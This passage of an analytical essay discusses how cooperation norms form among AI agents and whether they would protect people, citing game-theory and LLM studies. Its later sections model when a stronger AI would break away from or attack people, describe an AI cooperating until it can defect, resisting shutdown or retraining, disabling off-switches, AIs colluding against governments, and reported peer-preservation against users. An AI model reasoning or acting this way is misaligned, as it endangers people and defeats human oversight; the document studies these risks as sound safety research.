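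Ruling out cycles usually takes more time. If cooperative spells last 1,000 rounds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, a run that starts in one has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 rounds without a collapse. That chance falls to 5 per cent at 3,000 rounds. Six runs of 500 rounds can replace one run of 3,000 only if the risk of collapse does not grow with time, and in repeated games it often does.

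Most experiments with language models are much shorter. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of repeated games typically lasted no more than 10 rounds, so it extends its own games to 500. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts models by whether their contributions rose, fell, stayed fixed or oscillated over 15 rounds. These labels are useful, but a 60-round cycle would look like a steady rise or fall in such a short game.

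Investigators can save time by starting some runs with everyone cooperating and others with everyone defecting. If the runs approach the same level of cooperation, the population is heading toward that level. If they stay apart, both states probably sustain themselves, and a population stuck in defection needs an outside change rather than more time to start cooperating.

### Cooperation that rises and falls

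A population of tit-for-tat players can drift by chance towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can then exploit. In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, in which pairs play five rounds on average, a defector does better than everyone else once unconditional cooperators exceed 58 per cent of the population. Cooperation stays at 100 per cent throughout the drift, so observers cannot predict the collapse from the record of play.

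Recovery is also difficult, because tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only if they make up over 12.5 per cent of the population. Defection persists until enough tit-for-tat players appear together.

Nowak cites a 1987 proof by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum that no pure strategy, including tit-for-tat, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue. A pure strategy is one that never acts at random. Any strategy has to specify what to do in situations that never arise while everybody follows it, such as how to answer a defection where nobody defects. A newcomer that differs only in those situations earns exactly as much as the others, so selection cannot remove it. If such newcomers become common, a different strategy can create those situations and profit from how the newcomers respond.

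Nowak's August 2026 simulations show that cooperation can nevertheless last a very long time. Players copied successful strategies and occasionally tried random ones. Under strong selection, populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time when players tried a random strategy between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time. When that rate was below 0.01 per cent, defection was more common than cooperation. With suitable settings, cooperation remained high even when the helper lost 99.7 per cent as much as the recipient gained.

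This does not contradict the 1987 proof, because the population keeps a changing mixture of strategies. New reciprocators keep appearing and interrupting periods of defection, and in a large population the variety slows the drift towards leniency. In populations of 100, however, more experimentation shortened the cooperative periods. Most of the simulations also assume that each pair's game never ends, an assumption that fits few real relationships.

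A large population of identical AI agents lacks this variety, so one remedy is to mix agents that use different conditional strategies. The investigator should also occasionally plant a defector and measure the share of members that refuse to cooperate with it. The remedy is working if that share stops falling and cooperative periods become longer.

Longer memories can also make language models cooperate less. Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, longer memories reduced cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds, and 21 per cent when it could see 80. One defection provokes retaliation, and the record of both then stays in view for many rounds. Cooperation largely returned when the researchers replaced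 the history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, so the decline was caused by the content of the history rather than its length.

The remedy here is to show agents only the last few rounds of history. Removing all of it tends to make things worse, because reciprocity requires some memory. If the shorter memory works, cooperation should recover within a few rounds after a single planted defection.

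### Agents that do not respond to one another

Norms cannot form if members ignore how others react to them. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for such reactions on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Their data cover about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the network's launch in late January 2026 to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning to measure how similar any two posts were.

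| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The average post on different days | Almost constant after the first few days |
| Individual posts with one another | Remained dissimilar |
| Each agent's earlier and later posts | No common direction of change, and no movement towards the average |
| An agent's next ten posts with the highest- and lowest-rated of its previous ten | No more movement towards the highest-rated than if the votes had been shuffled |
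| An agent's posts before and after commenting on another's post | No more movement towards that post than towards a random one from the same day |
| The most influential agents each day | Few in number, and different from day to day |

The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

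Li and colleagues attribute these results to inertia and the lack of a shared memory. What an agent writes seems to depend on its model and initial prompt, and votes and conversations barely change it. The shuffled votes make this more convincing because they show how much apparent learning would arise by chance.

But the study measures what agents write about, which a norm need not affect. Agents could all stop insulting one another and still discuss different subjects. The data also cover less than two weeks, and agents may not act to win votes. When there was an incentive, agents did coordinate quickly, taking up a scheme for minting digital tokens in thousands of posts.

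Unresponsive agents can also cooperate, which makes the problem harder to see. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to put a combined 120 units into a shared pool. If the group fell short, the players lost their remaining savings with a known probability. Four of five commercial models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this only reduced their savings. No model consistently chose the most profitable response to partners with fixed strategies.

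A group of such agents can look as if it has a norm when each member is just dividing the target by six. In mixed groups, one agent that gave too little in the final round could make the group fail.

The remedy is to give agents a record of how others responded to their behaviour, and to attach consequences that influence what they do, such as access to future work. Investigators can then repeat the shuffled comparison. If agents move towards approved behaviour only when they see the real responses rather than shuffled ones, they are responding to one another.

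### Automation that hides intentions

People also need to see that others have chosen to cooperate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) paired 300 people who drove small robotic cars remotely and had to decide when to give way.

Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Automatic steering prevented reciprocity from emerging between drivers, and this effect persisted after the researchers switched it off. Letting drivers communicate did not help, because those with automatic steering rarely communicated.

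The researchers suggest that braking assistance supports people's own decisions, whereas steering assistance replaces them. This would matter for reciprocity because giving way is a favour only if the driver chose it. If the car swerves by itself, the other driver has no favour to return and learns nothing about what to expect next time. The experiment involved pairs of people with simple assistance, so its results are only suggestive for AI agents that negotiate or trade on someone's behalf.

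Designers could leave the decision to concede with the person, or have the system show who made it. They could test this by comparing assisted and unassisted pairs. If it works, assisted pairs should return favours about as often as unassisted pairs, and should continue to do so when the assistance is turned off.

### Calculation that crowds out cooperation

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length free-rode more than ordinary chat models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a single round of a four-player public goods game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, contributed in 20. When the researchers made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in only a third of trials, so reasoning reduced contributions even within the same model.

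Free-riding is the most profitable choice in a single round, so o1 may have reasoned correctly about the game. But over ten rounds, agents in groups of four o1 players earned an average of only 740 points, compared with 3,932 in groups of four GPT-4o players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let seven agents choose in each round between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed about 11 at its medium setting and never free-rode.

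It does not hold as a general rule for models of 2026. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. These reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones. Overall, GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o had in the same game (54 against 43 per cent), and Claude's rate barely changed between generations. But in the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated.

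Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at nearly the same rate with thinking (26.5 per cent) as without it (28.5 per cent). Cooperation rates shifted a great deal between generations, so these results may not hold for the models' successors.

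Reasoning can also help when agents' interests coincide. In *Sanzaru* (2026), team members had different information and had to work out a shared protocol. Teams made up of copies of one model succeeded 20 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 60 per cent with unlimited thinking. A model that reasons well may therefore be good at forming conventions and still free-ride when the payoffs reward it.

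If agents defect because they calculate that it pays, investigators can change that calculation by making future encounters likely, keeping records visible and not announcing the last round. They should then test the change by running the same model with extended thinking on and off. The change has worked if thinking no longer lowers contributions and cooperation does not drop in the final round.

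Training is another possibility. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. When the model had the longest memory, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98 per cent of the reasoning examples that passed their filter ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of what others do. Pairing it with a player that keeps defecting would test this, because a model that had learned to look ahead should stop cooperating.

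### Groups that cooperate only internally

According to Hutchins, a shared moral code also fails when the population splits into groups whose members deal mostly with each other. Members then have little reason to cooperate with outsiders, and the groups may compete over resources. People and AI agents could become two such groups.

This can happen even if nobody dislikes outsiders. In the earlier example with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of meeting again had to exceed one third for cooperation to hold. If members of the same group meet again 90 per cent of the time and members of different groups 10 per cent of the time, cooperation can hold inside the groups and fail between them.

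As a remedy, Hutchins proposes a hierarchy of groups, like cities within provinces within nations. Each group governs its own members and authorises representatives to make agreements with other groups. This can restore the prospect of meeting again, because the representatives will meet again even though two strangers from different groups may never do so. A population of 1,000 contains 499,500 possible pairs, but dividing it into ten groups of 100 leaves only 45 relationships between groups to maintain.

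For this to work, each group must punish its own members for cheating outsiders, even when the cheating benefits the group. Hutchins argues from history, but the evidence is mixed. Trade and shared laws have made another war between France and Germany unlikely, but nations have generally cooperated less well than individuals, and the United Nations cannot enforce its rules on them. Organisations with members from several groups, such as firms and scientific collaborations, may also help.

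Huynh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that mixing matters. They used the payoffs from their mixed groups to calculate which of their five models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of one six-player group, the model that contributed least was favoured, because within a group whoever gives less always earns more. In a population of 30 that met in random groups, the model that gave exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. In this larger population, an agent that helps its groups reach the target can earn more than a free-rider whose groups often fail.

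To test a hierarchy, investigators should measure cooperation within groups and between groups separately, before and after introducing it. If the hierarchy works, cooperation between groups should rise towards the level within groups, even among individuals who do not expect to meet again. When investigators stage cases of members cheating outsiders, the cheats' own groups should also penalise them.

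## When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

A group has a selfish reason to punish members who cheat outsiders only while it can gain from those outsiders or has reason to fear them. AI systems far more capable than people might have nothing to gain or fear from people, and so no selfish reason to punish other AI systems that cheat them. Anyone who hopes that shared norms will protect people from such systems has to answer this argument.

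Self-interested parties keep a norm for as long as they gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. When a norm rests on mutual advantage, each side keeps it because the other supplies something useful or could retaliate if cheated. A party that no longer needs what the other side supplies, and can take what it wants at little risk, loses both reasons, so it stops cooperating even if it bears the other side no ill will.

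### A breakaway calculation

In this example with invented numbers, a stronger party values income in each period at 0.9 times income in the period before. Cooperating with a weaker party earns it 3 per period, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. If it breaks away, it earns 2 per period alone, worth 20 in total, seizes resources worth 5 and loses 10 in the conflict. Breaking away is therefore worth 20 + 5 − 10 = 15, which is less than 30, so the stronger party cooperates.

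Now suppose it learns to earn 3 per period alone, and the cost of conflict falls to 2. Breaking away is worth 30 + 5 − 2 = 33, so cooperation ends. Changing one number at a time gives these values for breaking away, to compare with 30 for cooperating:

| | Conflict costs 10 | Conflict costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 2 per period alone | 15 | 23 |
| Earns 3 per period alone | 25 | 33 |

In this example, either the need for trade or the fear of conflict is enough to keep the peace. In general, the stronger party cooperates if

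(v − u)/(1 − γ) + k > s,

where v is what it earns per period by cooperating, u is what it earns alone, γ is the weight on the next period, k is the cost of conflict and s is what it can seize.

Patience encourages cooperation only if trade is profitable. Suppose people occupy land or use energy that the stronger party could use more productively, so that the stronger party would earn 3.4 per period without them. With a conflict cost of 10, it still cooperates when γ is 0.9, because breaking away is worth 29. When γ is 0.95, cooperating is worth 60 and breaking away 63, so the more patient party attacks.

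A party can also wait before breaking away. If it expects to reach the bottom-right cell of the table after ten periods, its best plan is to cooperate until then. This plan is worth about 31 at the start. An observer would see only cooperation during those ten periods. A weaker party that foresaw the break would have a reason to stop helping sooner or to attack first.

### When a shared code stops protecting the weak

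Hutchins lists several ways a shared moral code can fail. Apart from splits between groups of roughly equal strength, four of them are relevant to this case.

A code needs a group, so an AI system that gained a decisive lead before it had any rivals would have nobody to share one with. Hutchins considers this unlikely because several laboratories have models of comparable ability, and companies run each model as many copies with different instructions. The copies would have to solve their own cooperation problem before they could act together. A takeover would also require control of physical infrastructure, and robotics lags behind other kinds of AI.

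An imbalance of power is more likely. Physical strength is spread fairly evenly among people, so a few weaker people acting together can overpower the strongest, and nobody can rule a large group without help. But a country can add to its power by conquering another and taking its land and factories, and an AI system could do the same by seizing computers. In the calculation, this imbalance lowers the cost of conflict, k.

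Self-sufficiency raises u, what the stronger party earns alone. Few people can live well outside a society, but a country can survive with little trade, as North Korea does and Japan did under the Tokugawa shoguns. Hutchins expects AI systems to keep cooperating as long as people provide something of economic value, such as maintaining data centres. If the human share of the economy falls far enough, the danger that they will stop increases sharply.

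A shared code protects only members of the group, so the remaining condition is who counts as a member. European settlers in the Americas mostly excluded the people already living there, who were much weaker and with whom the settlers had little interest in trading. People have also excluded wild animals, most of which are in steep decline. AI agents might exclude people for a similar reason, since they can exchange information with one another far faster than with any person. Hutchins admits that this problem is unsolved. Simulations might show how to manage the other three conditions, but they cannot determine who ought to belong to the group.

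### Those with nothing to offer

Carlsmith makes a related objection to Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from bargaining. He imagines two egoists, Big and Little, who can each create either one happy day for himself or two for the other, so both gain by helping each other. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. That is more than the two he gets from cooperating, so Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to hold back. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2, and if Little could offer nothing, his interests would not count at all.

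Gauthier's Lockean proviso does not protect Little, because it restrains only people who want to cooperate with one another. People with severe disabilities, future generations and animals are in the same position, as is anyone who cannot tell an honest partner from a deceptive one, since Gauthier's agents keep their word only because others can partly see whether they will. Gauthier cannot reply, as other philosophers can, that a bargain covers only part of morality and that concern for the helpless comes from elsewhere, because his theory has to work for agents who care about nobody else. Carlsmith warns against assuming that powerful AI systems will become fair-minded cooperators just by becoming intelligent enough.

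Weak parties do sometimes survive. Liechtenstein has no army and has long lived peacefully beside countries that could easily occupy it. Its neighbours leave it alone because other states would object to an invasion, they accept limits on their own power, trade with it is worth more than its territory, and hardly anyone in those countries thinks invading it would be right. People who hope for peace with more capable AI systems appeal to versions of all these protections.

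### AI systems that check one another

The science fiction writer David Brin (2026) argues for relying on rivalry among a range of AI systems wide enough to hold one another accountable and stop any of them from becoming a monolith. In an interview about the book *AIlien Minds*, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin adds that every agent should have its own digital licence, and that people should use well-behaved AI to fight the rest. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people to its top positions, and that one accident or attack there could be catastrophic. Such an organisation would also put less effort into checking whether its own AI was deceiving it than a whole ecosystem would.

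Rivalry between AI systems could protect even people too weak to defeat any of them, because those people's support might decide which system won a conflict. In the calculation, cooperation would become the better choice again if other AI systems defended the weaker party and added only slightly more than 3 to the cost of conflict.

But the rivals need a reason to defend people. Doing so takes resources, and each AI system would prefer that another did it, which is the second-order free-rider problem again. The rivals could also share what they seize. If two AI systems that can each earn 3 alone split the seized 5 and the conflict loss of 2 equally, each gets 30 + 2.5 − 1 = 31.5, more than the 30 from cooperating with people. Mutual checks therefore depend on AI systems finding it harder to make a deal with one another than with people.

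There are reasons to doubt this. *Could a Company Overpower Nations* considers a world in which rival countries depend on AI-run militaries. Developers would probably train these systems in similar ways, so the American and Chinese systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems had different goals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted against their users' goals to protect another model. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Of the two, only a general aversion to harm would also protect people.

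### Norms that leave people out

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the group.

The incident weakens Hutchins's reassurance that separate agents would struggle to act together. Its implications for people depend on why the agents helped one another. i24NEWS reports three hypotheses from the sociologist Or Rubin. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the agents may have given in to one another's requests. They may have followed examples of solidarity in human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for reaching a shared objective. Agents that are merely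 agreeable might help people just as readily, and agents that imitate human solidarity might also help people, since most writing about it concerns them. Training that rewards teams of AI agents gives them no such reason to help anyone outside the team.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents favour their own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) assigned 64 language-model agents to two groups that differed only in name. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, and giving more to one always meant giving less to the other. The agents' bias towards their own group disappeared when they were told that the other group was entirely human, but it could persist when they were unsure whether the others were human.

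The researchers conclude that the models have learned a norm of fairness towards people, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with a person. That would be a serious weakness online, where people often act through software and an agent may seldom know for certain who it is dealing with. However, the agents were dividing points between others, so the experiment does not show whether they would keep to the norm if it meant fewer points for themselves.

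AI agents can also put people at a disadvantage without any sense of "us" and "them". In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by either a person or a language model. The models tended to prefer the items a language model had described. This may only reflect a preference for a certain writing style, and the models are old. But if AI agents came to make most purchases, this preference would take business away from people who write their own descriptions and shrink the gains from trade that keep the peace.

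AI agents could therefore have a stable norm of cooperating thoroughly with one another that gives people no protection. A researcher who measured only how agents treat one another would count this norm as a success.

### Limits on any one party's power

Societies already limit what their strongest members can do. Governments forbid private armies, tax the rich more heavily and break up monopolies. Elections also give poor people power that does not depend on wealth. Hutchins points out that the state enforcing these limits needs limits too. It can turn on its citizens if it becomes too strong, but it still has to be strong enough to stop warlords and gangs from taking over.

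The companies that build AI could also become the stronger side. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* calls for a predictable balance between AI companies and the American state, and says none exists. It argues that leading laboratories understand AI better than their regulators, and that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to seize power.

Limits can also apply to the AI systems themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests forbidding them from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They might also have to log how they use computing power. Because such a breach may do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much closer it brought the system to being ungovernable.

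People could also ensure that the stronger side still has a lot to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein note that an off-switch need not be reliable to deter an attack. In the worst case in the table, the stronger party expects to earn 30, seize 5 and lose 2 in the conflict. If an off-switch has a 10 per cent chance of working and leaving that party with nothing, breaking away is worth 0.9 × 35 − 2 = 29.5, slightly less than cooperating. This assumes that the AI system cannot disable the switch beforehand and that people will use it only in response to an attack. An AI system that expected them to use it anyway would have little to lose by attacking.

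The balance of power affects both whether there is peace and on what terms. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, people and AIs have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side expects to get 40 per cent by fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that. But if the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, they would expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting, and would accept peace only if people kept no more than about 2 per cent.

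All such limits depend on somebody imposing them before one party becomes too strong to be forced to obey. Companies and countries would have to accept them while competing with one another, which is itself a social dilemma.

### Legal rights that give AI systems a stake in peace

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. The underlying idea, Salib said in AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), is that how AI systems treat people will depend significantly on how people treat them.

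Under present law, an AI system belongs to its developer, which has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it if its goals differ from the developer's. A system that pursues long-term goals has reason to resist, because being shut down or retrained would keep it from achieving them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and AI. If both sides attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

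Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve the problem, because it benefits AI systems only at people's expense and people could withdraw it later. Trade benefits both sides. If each exchange of goods or services earns each side 3, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. The dilemma then becomes a coordination game, much as it does for people who hold Bicchieri's two expectations. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so each side still has to expect the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems the rights they need to trade would help create that expectation.

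Their figures leave out discounting. They say that including it would, in general, only mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the parties are very patient. If each exchange counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 30. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, that weight must exceed 0.9994. This is reasonable for parties that trade every day, since it means valuing next year at about 80 per cent of this year, but far-fetched for parties that trade once a year. Rights would therefore work best where people and AI systems deal with each other constantly.

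The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers while it did more valuable work.

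A stronger AI system may still gain by leaving some jobs to people, depending on what it is short of. It would gain if it had too few advanced computer chips, which people do not need to live. But people do need energy, so a system short of energy would have a reason to take theirs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their approach would then fail. They also accept that rights would not restrain an AI system powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing.

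The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from relations among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in defending the right to sue, they mention that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of Jewish merchants, even though this damaged the country's trade. Portugal as a whole lost, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds. Gains from trade protect the weaker side only if those who could attack it would lose the gains themselves.

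Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous. A system that had reason to keep the peace could use its earnings to become self-sufficient and well armed, moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights will almost certainly attack. If people could have kept control of such a system without giving it rights, giving it wealth would only add to the risk.

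The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too* calls legal personhood for AI "a profoundly bad idea". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says granting robots rights would be the dumbest thing humanity has ever done, "and probably the last". The article cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights. The poll suggests that rights would be hard to enact, but it doesn't show whether they would keep the peace.

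### Norms held for their own sake

All these replies are ways to keep it unprofitable to break away. An AI system that cared about people, or about keeping its word, would have a reason to cooperate even when breaking away was profitable. In the calculation, it would need to value keeping the norm at just over 3 to accept 30 instead of 33. Salib and Goldstein's own proposal relies on penalties, but they cite a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to train AI systems to be motivated to obey the law. The two could work together, since penalties stop working once a system is strong enough to ignore them.

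This reply avoids Carlsmith's objection because caring about Little does not depend on what Little can offer. Carlsmith thinks the weak need this kind of protection. But the reply works only if developers can produce the motive itself, not just behaviour that resembles it under observation. A selfish system that planned to break away after ten periods would behave just as well until then. The norm must also apply to people in situations that the training did not cover. It might easily fail to, because the fairness of Wang, Gu and colleagues' agents towards people depended on the agents being sure that they were dealing with people.

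Hutchins doubts that built-in kindness would last. An agent that lost it, through a random change or because someone removed it, could spread by exploiting the others. Yet empathy has survived in people, probably because they avoid or punish those who seem to lack it. Developers could do something similar by discarding models that lack kindness, as long as they control which models get copied and can tell real kindness from a good imitation.

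### What small experiments can show

Most experiments with people and AI agents give both sides similar powers. Everyone starts with the same number of tokens, and nobody can take another player's tokens or leave the game with the proceeds. These experiments test whether a norm holds while both sides gain from it, but a much stronger AI system might no longer gain from it.

A few studies come closer to the case of unequal power. In von Schenk and colleagues' one-off encounters, some people chose the less selfish division even though neither side could expect future favours, so self-interest does not explain all cooperation. But people showed much less restraint when nobody received the machine's winnings. An AI system that did not count people as members of its group might show them just as little restraint.

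Researchers could turn the breakaway table into an experiment. An AI agent would play a long repeated game with a weaker partner and could leave at any time, taking some of the partner's tokens. The experimenter would vary what the agent could earn alone and what it would lose by leaving. A self-interested agent would leave in only one of the four conditions, so an agent that stayed in all four would have some other reason to cooperate. Repeating the test with partners described as people, as AI agents or as unknown would show whether that reason extended to people.

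Restraint in such a test would be weak evidence of how a system with real power would behave. Models often detect when they are being tested, only a few tokens would be at stake, and a system that expected to become stronger would have reason to behave well for now. Exploitation would be stronger evidence, unless the agent was treating the task as a game in which taking tokens harms nobody. If it took from partners it believed to be real people whenever this brought it a small gain, there would be little reason to expect restraint when it stood to gain much more.
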